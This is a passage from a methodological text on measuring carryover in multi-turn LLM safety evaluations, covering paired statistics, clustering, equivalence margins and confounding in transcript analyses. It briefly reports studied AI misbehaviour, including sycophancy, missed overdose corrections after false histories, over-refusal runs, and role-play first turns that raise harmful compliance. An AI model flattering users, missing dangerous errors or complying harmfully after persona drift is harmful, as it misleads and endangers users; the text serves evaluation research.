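Qing and colleagues' results suggest that carryover remains in their averages. If the square had removed the influence of earlier questions, its average should have matched the score for questions asked alone, apart from random error. Before extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 55.5% of questions correctly when each was asked alone, 58.2% when they were asked in their original order, and 57.3% on average over the square. After conventional multi-turn training, the three figures were 71.2%, 77.4% and 73.6%.

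They also report a stricter score, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every order. For the untrained version of the same model, it was only 38.5%. This score helps find fragile answers, but it mixes order effects with ordinary variation and depends on the length of the conversation. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering a question correctly each time will be right in both of two orders 81% of the time, but in all of eight orders only 43% of the time. Running a single order eight times would provide a baseline.

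Balancing neighbours is also less useful for language models than for people or patients, because every earlier question is normally still in the context. Suppose question 1 adds 0.10 to the next question, 0.06 to the one after that and 0.02 to the third. In the same square, questions 2 and 3 gain an average of 0.04 and question 4 gains 0.03, so even comparisons among those three are slightly unfair. Qing and colleagues warn against using the method when questions depend strongly on earlier context.

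Four orders of four questions produce 16 answers, the same number as running each question four times in its own branch. The square's only saving is that the model processes the history 4 times instead of 16.

If a battery is unavoidable, the evaluator should use every question order equally often after both the false history and the control history. Any effect that one question has on the next then cancels out of the comparison, provided that the effect is the same after both histories. It differs in the ibuprofen example, because the false history changes the first answer and therefore how that answer affects later ones. The first answer in each conversation has no earlier test question to affect it. Each question comes first in a quarter of the conversations, so the evaluator can calculate the content effect from the first answers alone and check whether the full set gives a similar figure.

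### When the two orders transfer different amounts

Experimental psychologists use the term *asymmetric transfer* when doing task A first changes performance on task B by a different amount than doing B first changes performance on A. Counterbalancing can't correct for this. Kang describes a 1997 Gallup poll that illustrates the problem. Half the respondents said whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was, while the other half answered in the opposite order.

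| | Asked first | Asked second | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Clinton | 50% | 57% | 53.5% |
| Difference | 18 points | 3 points | 10.5 points |

Asking about Clinton first lowered Gore's rating by 8 points, while asking about Gore first raised Clinton's by 7. Gore led by 18 points among people who had not yet heard the other name and by 3 among people who had. The counterbalanced average is a lead of 10.5 points, which matches neither group.

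A model could produce the same pattern with a very simple habit, which Kang analyses. Suppose that with probability r it repeats its previous answer, and otherwise it answers as it would in a fresh context. If question A alone gets "yes" 90% of the time, question B alone gets "yes" 50% of the time, and r is 0.2, then:

- B after A: 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58%
- A after B: 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 90 = 82%

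The habit is the same in both orders, but it raises one question's rate by 8 points and lowers the other's by 8. The difference between the questions is 40 points when each is asked first and 24 when each is asked second, so the counterbalanced average is 32.

Checking only how often the two answers disagreed would miss this effect. In the Gallup poll, 22.1% of respondents gave different answers about the two politicians in one order and 22.5% did in the other, which suggests that order had almost no effect. Comparing each question's rate in first position with its rate in second position reveals the effect. If the two rates differ, the first-position rate is the one that the other question can't have influenced.

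## Estimating the effect and sizing the study

The 12-point drop in the running example came from a single paracetamol question, which the evaluator asked 100 times after each history. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for that drop is about 2 to 22 points. More runs would narrow the interval, but estimating the effect on dose errors in general requires many different questions.

### A worked estimate

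Suppose the evaluator writes 400 items, each with a different dose error and its own pair of histories. The model answers every item once after the control history and once after the false history:

| | Corrected after false history | Missed after false history |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected after control history | 300 | 48 |
| Missed after control history | 24 | 28 |

The model corrects 348 errors (87%) after the control history and 324 (81%) after the exposure. Only the 72 items where the two outcomes disagree contribute to the difference. To estimate it, the evaluator scores each item +1 if the model corrects the error only after the control history, −1 if only after the exposure, and 0 otherwise. Then:

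1. The average score is (48 − 24)/400 = 0.06, a drop of 6 percentage points.
2. The average squared score is 72/400 = 0.18, the share of pairs that disagree.
3. The variance is 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.1764, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.42.
4. The standard error is 0.42/√400 = 0.021.
5. The 95% interval is 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.021, or 0.019 to 0.101.

So there is fairly good evidence of carryover, but the true drop could easily be 2 points or 10.

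Pairing makes the estimate more precise because an item that is easy after one history is usually easy after the other. Treating the same answers as two unrelated samples would raise the standard error to 0.026, and the evaluator would need about 50% more items to regain the lost precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired differences for this reason whenever two conditions share questions.

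An easy way to check the whole procedure is to compare the control history with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* made a similar comparison by sampling each of 40 model configurations twice. On one set of questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. If a control-against-control comparison regularly shows "carryover", the fault is in the software, the grader or the standard errors.

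### What counts as one observation

The standard error of 0.021 assumes that the 400 items are independent. Suppose the evaluator had instead written only 20 pairs of histories and used each for 20 dose questions. One false history might happen to be unusually persuasive and lower the correction rate on all 20 of its questions. The *design effect* is the factor by which this clustering multiplies the variance:

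design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of observations in a cluster. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. In a paired study, the relevant ICC is that of the paired differences, because anything that lowers both correction rates by the same amount cancels out.

With m = 20 and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. The 400 items carry as much information as 205 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 0.029. With only 20 clusters, the multiplier for a 95% interval also rises, from 1.96 to 2.09. The same model answers now give an interval from −0.001 to 0.121, which includes zero.

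Sid-Ali's study of earlier verdicts had 8,387 scores but only 63 test items, or about 133 scores per item. With an ICC of 0.066 for items, the design effect is 9.7, so the scores carry about as much information as 870 independent ones. Sid-Ali used the ICC for items because it was larger than the one for models, which was 0.026. But the design effect also grows with cluster size, and there were only 12 models, with about 700 scores each. Clustering by model gives a design effect of 19, so for a claim about language models in general, and not just those 12, the data are equivalent to only about 440 independent scores.

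The effect of clustering on the standard error varies too much between tests for a standard allowance to work. In Miller's examples from real tests, accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on one set of reading questions and raised it by only 10% on another.

Repeated runs of one item also form a cluster, so ten runs of each of 40 items do not provide 400 independent observations. For each item, the evaluator should average the runs after each history and subtract one average from the other, then calculate the standard error from the 40 differences.

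### Turns within a conversation

An evaluator might also score every reply after the exposure, for example to see whether the model agrees with the user more often during the spreadsheet turns. Each conversation then yields 29 scores, but the evaluator assigned its history only once, and neighbouring replies tend to resemble each other. (The correlation between each turn's value and the previous turn's is called *lag-1 autocorrelation*.)

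Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured how much treating turns as independent can inflate the number of significant results. The data were 202 conversations between four German-speaking users and four chatbots, with 11,639 pairs of messages and replies. Schessl ran 113 tests of whether automatic measures of the text correlated with labels from a judge model, such as whether a reply was manipulative. When the tests treated every turn as independent, 65 correlations were significant after a correction for multiple testing. When Schessl resampled whole conversations instead, 30 of those 65 (46.2%) were no longer significant. One of these was a correlation of 0.186 over 11,395 turns, which would be highly significant if the turns were independent but had a p-value of 0.059 when whole conversations were resampled.

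Part of the problem is autocorrelation, for which there is an approximate correction:

effective number of turns = n × (1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

Here n is the number of turns, and a and b are the lag-1 autocorrelations of the two quantities. In Schessl's worked example, n is 200, a is 0.8 and b is 0.33, so the turns count as about 116 independent ones and the p-value rises from 0.034 to 0.11. But all 65 correlations would have passed with this correction alone. The failures appeared only with resampling, which also accounts for lasting differences between conversations.

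A stricter test misses some real associations too, so the 46.2% does not estimate how many findings were false. The figure is also specific to these data, in which one user supplied 79.1% of the turns, and it falls to 36.1% under another way of handling undefined values at the start of conversations. The shares were 0%, 0% and 5.3% in three public collections of human conversations, which each had at least a thousand conversations and labels that hardly persisted from turn to turn.

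In simulations with no true association, the ordinary test found one in up to 70.6% of cases when both quantities were autocorrelated. With Schessl's method, which requires a significant result from both the correction and the resampling, the rate was at most 6.2%.

### Choosing an analysis

| Data | Analysis |
|---|---|
| Independent items, one answer after each history | Paired differences, as in the worked estimate |
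| Independent items, several runs after each history | Average the runs for each item, then paired differences |
| Items that share a history, or paraphrases of one question | Clustered bootstrap |
| Every probe used with every pair of histories, or several models | Mixed model |

In a *clustered bootstrap*, a program draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original study. It recalculates the drop from this sample, repeats both steps thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument* resampled questions this way, keeping the six paraphrases of each together. The method becomes unreliable with few clusters, and even 20 is rather few.

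A *mixed model* is a regression that estimates an average effect while allowing for several sources of variation, such as probes and histories. In a carryover test, it should let the effect of the exposure vary between probes and between histories. If only the baseline can vary, the interval will usually be too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles paired and clustered comparisons for evaluators who don't want to program them.

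### How many repeats to buy

Miller splits the variance of a paired difference into a part that comes from the items and a part that comes from random word choice. In simplified notation:

standard error = √((V + W/K)/n)

V is the variance of the true effect across items, W is the variance due to run-to-run randomness, K is the number of runs per item after each history, and n is the number of items. Suppose a pilot splits the variance of 0.1764 in the worked estimate into V = 0.03 and W = 0.1464:

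| Runs per item after each history | Standard error, 400 items | Standard error if the extra runs go to new items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.007 |

For the same number of runs, new items are at least as good as repeats, but someone has to write and check them. If a new item costs c times as much as one more pair of runs, the best K is √(c × W/V). With c = 5 and the figures above, that is about 5 runs.

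Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that run-to-run noise was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so repeated runs were often worthwhile. On a 164-question coding test without pairing or averaging, two models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. With both, 2 to 4 points was enough. The balance between the two kinds of noise may differ when comparing one model under two histories, so the evaluator needs a pilot with at least two runs per item to estimate V and W.

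Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the number of repeats needed. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, every chance becomes 0 or 1. This removes the run-to-run noise but triples the variance between questions.

### Showing that carryover is small

Suppose a smaller study with 100 items finds a 3-point drop, again with 18% of pairs disagreeing. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 11 points, so the result isn't significant, but the data are compatible with a drop almost twice as large as the one in the worked estimate. Reporting "no carryover" would repeat the mistake in the two-stage procedure for crossover trials.

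In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, a cheaper version of an existing one, performed as well as the original. None stated an equivalence margin in advance. Singh also analysed 1,707 comparisons from public records, and in 71% of them the data showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

To show that an effect is small, the evaluator sets an equivalence margin and runs *two one-sided tests*. One tests whether any drop is smaller than the margin, and the other tests whether any rise is. If both are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin in both directions. In the worked estimate, the 90% interval is 0.025 to 0.095, which extends beyond a margin of 0.05, so that study doesn't establish equivalence at that margin.

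An effect can be statistically significant and still small enough to ignore. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the margin of 10.

To plan a study with a margin of 0.05, 18% of pairs disagreeing and 80% power if there is truly no effect, the calculation is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.18/0.05² ≈ 617 pairs

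The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 1.282 comes from the 80% power. When the true effect is zero, random error can push the interval past the margin on either side. The 20% chance of failure therefore splits into 10% for each side, and 1.282 is the normal value that leaves 10% in one tail. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) uses the same rule for the normal approximation.

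Singh's formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which puts the whole 20% on one side. It would give 446 pairs here, with real power of only about 60%. Singh's published sample sizes are therefore too small by the same proportion. But 446 is the right number for an evaluator who only wants to show that the drop is smaller than 5 points and doesn't mind a rise. This one-sided question is often reasonable in safety work, as long as the evaluator chooses it before seeing the data.

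Both figures rest on optimistic assumptions. If the true effect is a 2-point drop, the two-sided test needs about 1,230 pairs, because the effect is closer to the margin. The design effect of 1.95 from the shared histories would raise the 617 to about 1,200. With the values of V and W above, running each item four times after each history would reduce the number of items needed to about 230, though this requires about 920 pairs of runs.

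If the test fails, the evaluator can still report the smallest margin that the data would have supported, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does. In the worked estimate, that margin is about 9.5 points.

### Margins for rare but grave outcomes

The choice of margin needs a reason. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a 5-point margin because its groups of models differed by 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. Basing the margin on differences between models is sensible when choosing between them, but a drop that is small compared with those differences can still do unacceptable harm.

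Suppose a model misses a potentially fatal overdose 0.2% of the time after the control history. With an equivalence margin of 5 percentage points, a miss rate of almost 5.2% after the false history would count as equivalent, even though it is almost 26 times as high. *The Role of Outcome Response Rate in Planning Biosimilar Studies* describes the same problem in drug trials, where a fixed margin of 0.05 corresponds to a different risk ratio at each base rate.

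A better starting point is the number of extra failures that would be tolerable. If users ask 100,000 such questions a month in long conversations, a 5-point margin allows up to 5,000 additional missed overdoses a month, and a 0.1-point margin allows up to 100. With the smaller margin, the two-sided test needs about 34,000 pairs, even if only 0.4% of pairs disagree.

Few evaluators can run a study that large, but they can still learn something useful with fewer runs. One way is to put an upper bound on the failure rate. If the model never misses the overdose in 3,000 independent runs after the false history, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%. This doesn't isolate carryover, but for a grave outcome the total failure rate may matter more. Evaluators can also use token probabilities if the provider reveals them and the model answers in a single token without reasoning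 first. They can then read the chance of a wrong answer directly, and could notice a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% without waiting for failures to occur.

### Several gaps and probes

With four gaps and ten probes, an evaluator can run 40 tests. If there is no carryover, two of them will be significant at the 5% level on average, and if the tests are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one significant result. The best protection against such false positives is to name one main comparison in advance, such as the average effect over all ten probes at the longest gap.

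If the question is whether carryover fades, the planned comparison should be the effect at the shortest gap minus the effect at the longest. Testing for significance at each gap separately can mislead. Suppose the drop is 6 points with no gap and 3.5 points after eight turns, each with a standard error of 2.1 points. Only the first drop is significant, but the difference between them is 2.5 points with a standard error of 3.0, which is hardly any evidence of fading.

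The remaining tests need a correction for multiple testing. The Bonferroni method divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 40 tests would need a p-value of 0.125% or lower. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and aims to limit the expected share of false findings among those reported. Neither method corrects standard errors that ignore clustering. In Schessl's simulations, applying Benjamini–Hochberg to turn-level p-values and then rechecking each result that passed produced an average share of false findings as high as 68.2%. Applying it to p-values that already allowed for clustering kept the average at or below 3.9%.

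To claim that carryover is negligible at *every* gap, the evaluator needs all four equivalence tests to succeed, so no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary. But if the tests are independent and each has 80% power, all four will succeed only 41% of the time.

### Missing answers

Graders can't always classify a reply, and the share they can't classify may depend on the history. Suppose that out of 400 replies in each arm, the grader finds 340 corrections and 8 unclear replies after the control history, and 312 corrections and 20 unclear replies after the false history:

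| Treatment of unclear replies | Control history | False history | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 86.7% | 82.1% | 4.6 points |
| All count as missed errors | 85% | 78% | 7 points |
| All count as corrections | 87% | 83% | 4 points |
| Whatever makes the drop smallest | 85% | 83% | 2 points |
| Whatever makes the drop largest | 87% | 78% | 9 points |

The last two rows give the limits of how far the missing information could shift the estimate. If they lead to different conclusions, a person should read the unclear replies without knowing which conversation history preceded each one.

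The evaluator can remove much of this uncertainty by defining the outcome properly beforehand. A reply that leaves the user unsure whether 8 grams is too much has not corrected the error, so it should count as a miss. The evaluator can instead rerun technical failures such as timeouts, using the same rule in both arms. *A Calibrated Instrument* separately reports how often a model used up its token allowance without answering. In a carryover test, a model could run out of tokens more often after one history than the other.

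Errors in automatic scoring can be larger than the effect under study. Singh scored the same answers to school mathematics problems with two standard filters and got an accuracy of 23.2% with one and 56.6% with the other. The stricter filter rejected answers such as "$18" because of the dollar sign. Sid-Ali's first scoring program had more patterns for recognising "no" than "yes" and checked for "no" first. A more balanced version changed 1,643 answers from "no" to "yes". If a conversation history changes the format of the model's replies, faults like these will affect one arm of the study more than the other.

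### When the model changes during the study

A provider can update a model without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations with chatbots about conspiracies and delusions. When they tested the same API endpoint again two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.

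Besides running the branches in mixed order, the evaluator can send both requests for an item within a few minutes of each other. An update between pairs then affects both answers in each later pair, so its general effect on accuracy cancels out. Both requests should also go to the same server where possible, because *A Calibrated Instrument* found that scores for an unmodified open model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

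The evaluator should request a dated version of the model where one exists, and save any version identifier returned with each reply. Some providers offer only an undated name, as Sid-Ali found with two Claude models. The evaluator can then repeat a small, fixed set of control items every day and look for a sudden change in the results. Carryover should be estimated separately before and after any such change, because an update may have changed the model's susceptibility to earlier turns as well as its accuracy.

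## Why persistence in transcripts is not proof of carryover

In the designs described so far, the evaluator chooses the history. Using recorded conversations would avoid that work, and companies and researchers already hold huge numbers of them. Suppose an analyst goes through 10,000 real chats and finds that the model lets a false statement pass 40% of the time after letting the previous one pass, compared with 15% after correcting it. It looks as though failing once makes the model more likely to fail again.

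The model tends to catch obvious mistakes and miss obscure ones, and users differ in which kind they make. Someone who has made one obscure mistake will probably make another. The model would then tend to miss several mistakes in a row, even if each reply depended only on the latest message.

### Measuring persistence with a transition matrix

*Old Habits Die Hard* measures carryover partly from runs like these. The researchers built 20-turn conversations from benchmark questions and recorded whether each reply showed a particular behaviour: refusal, hallucination (a false answer) or sycophancy (here, following the user's confidence or self-doubt instead of the facts).

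They then counted how often each kind of reply followed the other. The results form a *transition matrix*, which for refusals looks like this:

| Previous reply | Refuses next | Answers next |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | a | 1 − a |
| Answered | 1 − b | b |

The *trace* is the sum of the diagonal, a + b. If the previous reply makes no difference, the model refuses at the same rate, r, in both rows, so the diagonal entries are r and 1 − r and the trace is 1. In general, the trace minus 1 equals the refusal rate after a refusal minus the refusal rate after an answer. A trace of 1.57 means the model's refusal rate is 57 percentage points higher after a refusal than after an answer.

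Across three open models, the traces averaged 1.12 and 1.13 for hallucination (on two sets of trivia questions), 1.14 and 1.33 for sycophancy, and 1.57 and 1.59 for refusal. The project's web page labels the refusal results "Strongest carryover". *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) repeats this causal reading, citing the work for the phenomenon of models "being trapped by conversation history".

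### A model with no memory

The questions in each of these conversations were on similar topics, so a request the model refuses is likely to appear next to others it would refuse anyway. A simple calculation shows roughly how much persistence this can produce.

Imagine a model that reads only the latest question. Half the questions are of type X, which it refuses 90% of the time, and half are of type Y, which it refuses 10% of the time. Neighbouring questions are of the same type 90% of the time. Suppose the model has just refused.

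1. The question it refused was of type X with a probability of 90%, because type X accounts for nine in ten refusals.
2. The next question is of type X with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.
3. The model therefore refuses the next question with a probability of 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 75.6%.

By symmetry, a model that has just answered will answer again 75.6% of the time, so the trace is 1.51 even though the model has no access to anything said earlier. If every conversation contained only one type of question, the trace would be 1.64. Real question sets are more varied, so the calculation doesn't establish that the published traces arose this way. It does mean that a trace of 1.57 alone is very weak evidence of carryover.

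If the evaluator shuffles the questions, the next one is equally likely to be of either type, whatever came before. The memoryless model then refuses half the time, whether it has just refused or answered, so the trace falls to 1. *Old Habits Die Hard* includes a similar test, with conversations that mix unrelated topics. The refusal traces fell to 1.09 and 1.04, and the paper concludes that inconsistent topics remove the carryover. A model may well start afresh when the topic changes, but the memoryless model shows the same drop without ever having any carryover.

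The paper's test of longer memory has the same problem. The researchers measured how much more likely a behaviour was after several turns that all showed it than when the earliest of those turns did not. The difference was large for the previous turn, and smaller but still positive for turns two and three steps back. In the memoryless example, the corresponding differences are 51, 20 and 3 percentage points. Each earlier refusal is more evidence of the type of question in that part of the conversation, so it helps predict the next reply without influencing it.

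Economists have long faced this problem. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) distinguishes true state dependence, where past behaviour affects present behaviour, from spurious dynamics caused by lasting differences between individuals, and cites work by James Heckman from 1978 and 1981. The spurious part can be larger. *State Dependence and Unobserved Heterogeneity in the Extensive Margin of Trade* (2020) studied whether countries that export to each other in one year do so again in the next, and attributed only about 23% of the persistence to true state dependence.

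Research on social networks has a similar problem. Friends may behave alike because they influence each other or because similar people become friends. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that separating these explanations requires strong assumptions. Answers in a conversation may likewise be alike because earlier turns influenced later ones or because the questions were similar, but an evaluator can ask each question alone.

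### What the internal measurements add

*Old Habits Die Hard* also compares the models' internal activations when they show a behaviour and when they don't. It expresses the difference as an angle, which averaged 42 and 52 degrees on the two refusal sets but only about 11 degrees for hallucination. Larger angles tended to accompany larger traces across the models and question sets (rank correlation 0.78).

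The angles are good evidence that these models represent refusing and answering quite differently, but poor evidence of carryover. When the researchers mixed the topics, the traces fell sharply while the angles stayed about the same. A memoryless model could also produce the correlation. If a behaviour depends strongly on the type of question, its two states may look very different internally, and a series of similar questions will produce long runs of the same behaviour.

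The researchers also found that when a model's behaviour changed between turns, its activations typically moved by only about three-quarters of the full angle. They interpret the shortfall as a trace of the previous state. However, a model is most likely to respond differently to two similar questions when both are borderline, and the activations for two borderline questions might be closer together even without carryover. The researchers acknowledge that their correlation doesn't strictly demonstrate causality.

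### Holding the question fixed

One experiment in the paper does address the objection. The researchers reduced the pool to 200 questions so that the same ones would recur, then looked at questions that appeared after both kinds of reply. They ran this test on one model, Llama 3.1. Adding the two percentages that they report for each set gives a figure comparable to a trace:

| Behaviour and question set | Similar topics, three models | Mixed topics, three models | Same question, Llama only |
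|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Sorry-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a right answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

If each question has equal weight after both kinds of reply, a memoryless model should score 1 in the last column. All six figures are higher, so the history probably has some effect. But the gap for refusals is 17 points on one set and 5 on the other, compared with 57 and 59 in the main results. The gap for sycophancy shrinks much less. Refusal may therefore appear to have the strongest carryover largely because of the questions. The comparison is rough, since the columns cover different models and the paper gives no confidence intervals for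 the last column.

Another result supports this. Of the Sorry-Bench questions that came up more than once in the similar-topic conversations, Llama answered some times and refused other times on only 9.7%. It always answered or always refused the rest, although its behaviour had little chance to vary on any question that appeared only twice.

Even when the question is the same across transcripts, the evaluator did not assign the reply that came before it. Refusals usually follow more dangerous requests than other replies do, and such a request may itself make the model more cautious. That would be carryover from the user's message, and the model's refusal might have contributed nothing.

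### The missing control

The most direct check is to ask each question in a fresh context, then put the answers in the original order and calculate the trace. The researchers began every conversation with one example exchange, so each fresh context should include that example too. Any persistence in the trace must come from the order of the questions, since no answer could have influenced another.

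For the memoryless model, both traces would be 1.51. If a real model had a trace of 1.57 in conversation and 1.51 in fresh contexts, most of the persistence would come from the questions. The difference between the two traces is only a rough guide to carryover, because a history can make a model refuse more often overall without making its refusals come in runs. A better method is to run each question several times in both settings and compare its refusal rates, which gives the total effect of the conversation.

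*Not One Belief* (2026) gives an example of errors that persist even without the earlier conversation. It identified 81 trivia items that the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered wrongly twice in a row. Repeating the question corrected only three of them by the tenth turn, and asking only the original question in a fresh chat corrected none. When the user supplied the right answer, the model got between 75% and 95% of the items right, depending on the wording. The errors persisted mostly because the model didn't know the answers, though the transcript alone would make it look trapped by its first mistake.

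The fresh-context control has to keep any context the question needs to make sense. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 scenarios, such as translation exercises and imaginary worlds, each with 20 requests that are harmless within it. DeepSeek-R1's rate of full compliance fell from 70% over the first five requests to 56% over all 20. The researchers attribute the drop to departures from the expected answers, which accumulate as the model reads its earlier replies. They also ran the requests without context, but many are harmless only within their scenario, so refusing them may then be correct.

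The procedure suggests another explanation for the decline. The model receives the scenario only with the first request. After that, its input contains only the new request and up to four of its latest replies. It may refuse more often because the input no longer includes the scenario that shows why the request is harmless. A better control would repeat the scenario with every request and remove only the earlier replies.

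### Assigning the refusal

Asking questions in fresh contexts tests whether the history matters, but not which part of it does. To measure the effect of a refusal, the evaluator has to decide which conversations contain one. Jordan (2026) comes close to this in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, giving nine commercial models the same 60 requests for critical opinions, either in a fresh context or after an extreme request on another topic, written to be refused.

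The unrelated refusal made two models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, more willing to comply with the next request and five others significantly less willing. But a harmless factual exchange about the same topic as the request also lowered compliance in all nine models, by about 18 points on average, so some of the drop after a refusal may come from having any earlier exchange. Jordan notes that the design lacks a harmless exchange on an *unrelated* topic, which would help separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of any earlier exchange.

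Persistence and carryover can have opposite signs, as in the result for the Opus models. Suppose that in the counterexample each refusal makes the model 10 percentage points less likely to refuse the next question. It then refuses type X questions 80% of the time after a refusal and 90% after an answer, and type Y questions 0% and 10% of the time, respectively. With the same ordering of questions, the trace is still about 1.38. An analyst reading the transcripts would conclude that each refusal makes another more likely, when it actually makes another less likely.

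### When the user's messages carry the history

A transcript can also make the history seem less important than it is. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how far models drift from their usual helpful-assistant character. They found a direction in three open models' activations that separates this character from others, such as ghosts and prophets, and measured each reply's position along it. Other models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three open models stayed close to the assistant character in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in those about emotional problems and the nature of AI.

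To explain the drift, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used them to predict the next reply's position. The messages accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the model's earlier position, but add that the message itself depends on the conversation.

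That caveat is serious. One of the messages associated with drift begins "You're still hedging", which makes sense only as a reaction to earlier replies. At least two very different models would fit the regression results:

- *The history has no effect.* The position depends only on the latest message. The change then depends on the last two messages, but the regression uses only one of them. Ignoring random variation, the latest message explains (1 − r)/2 of the variation in the change, where r is the correlation between neighbouring positions. If r is 0.8, that is 10%.
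- *The latest message has no effect.* The model keeps roughly the same position throughout, whatever the user writes, and the user adapts to the model's tone. The messages then predict the position very well, because they reflect where the model already was. They explain little of the change, which is just noise.

Reality is probably somewhere between these extremes, and likely closer to the first, since a request to debug code should affect the answer more than the tone of earlier chat does. To find out, a researcher could use a branching design, stopping some coding conversations and some emotional ones at the same turn and adding the same self-contained messages to all of them. With invented scores, where 100 is the usual assistant character, the results might be:

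| History | Latest message about code | Latest message about distress |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 50 |
| Emotional | 74 | 40 |

The latest message changes the score by 30 or 34 points, and the history changes it by 6 or 10. Ordinary transcripts mostly contain the cells that score 80 and 40, because people discussing code tend to send another message about code. Without the other two cells, nobody can tell how much of the 40-point difference comes from the latest message and how much comes from the history.

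Lu and colleagues ran another experiment that is closer to this design. They created 2,750 first turns by combining 275 assigned roles with 10 harmless questions, then followed each with the same 440 harmful requests. First turns further from the assistant character led to more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Similarity between questions can't explain this, because the requests were the same after every first turn. But the instruction to play the role stayed in the context, so a model told to be a demon was still under that instruction when it received the harmful request. A test of carryover would need to end the role-play before the request, for example with a message telling the model to answer as itself again. A control history would contain the same message after an ordinary first turn.

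### What transcripts are good for

Persistence can be useful for prediction even when the earlier failure doesn't cause the later one. If a model that has missed one medical error is much more likely to miss the next, a company can send the rest of that conversation to a stricter checker. This works equally well if the real cause is a user who makes obscure mistakes. But in that case, deleting the first error from the context probably wouldn't stop the model from missing the second.

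Transcripts also show how often a situation arises. In the running example, an experiment might find that an argument about history lowers the dose-correction rate by 12 percentage points, while logs show that such an argument comes before only one dose question in 5,000. The evaluator needs both numbers to judge how much harm the effect causes. Counting these cases requires no causal assumption, but the margins of error must still account for correlation between turns in the same conversation.

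Finally, recorded conversations are useful for designing experiments. An analyst who notices that missed errors come in runs can ask each logged question in a fresh context, which takes little effort. If the runs remain, the questions probably cause them. If the runs disappear, the analyst can replay the conversations with and without the first missed error, as *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* does with single replies. Randomly varying the gap between that error and the next question would then show how long the influence lasts, which a transition matrix can't show.

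## Judging published multi-turn and long-context safety evaluations

Most published safety evaluations fall between a branching experiment and an analysis of transcripts. The researchers control part of the conversation, usually to find out how well a model behaves in long conversations rather than to measure carryover. Readers may still take a falling score as proof that earlier turns damaged later ones. Seven questions can help them check whether an evaluation's design supports that conclusion.

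### Seven questions to ask

1. Did every arm get the same probe? If not, the later question may simply have been harder, so a reader can't attribute the difference in scores to the history. The main results of *Old Habits Die Hard* have this weakness.

2. Did the researchers include a matched control history? Without one, they can show that a conversation changed the answer, but not that its content did. In *AMEL*, an even mix of verdicts changed the models' answers about as much as a run of rejections.

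3. Did the exposure end before the measurement? If the user is still pressing, the model may be reacting to the latest message, and a reader can't call the result a lingering effect.

4. Did the gap vary at random? A study with a single gap can show carryover at that distance. It can't show whether the influence fades, or how quickly.

5. If the researchers edited recorded conversations, did they also rerun them unedited? If not, a reader can't credit the edit with an improvement, because failures often go better on a second attempt, as the experiments with sharded tasks showed.

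6. Was the grader blind to the history? If not, the history may have changed the grade and left the reply as it was.

7. Does the analysis allow for dependence between scores? If not, the estimate may be right, but its interval is probably too narrow. A reader can't tell whether the effect is due to chance or would hold for other prompts.

An evaluation can fail several of these checks and still be useful. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often the model fails in realistic long conversations, and it can measure that without a control history. If the share of safe replies falls from 95% at turn 1 to 60% at turn 50, the company has a good reason to delay the release, whatever the cause.

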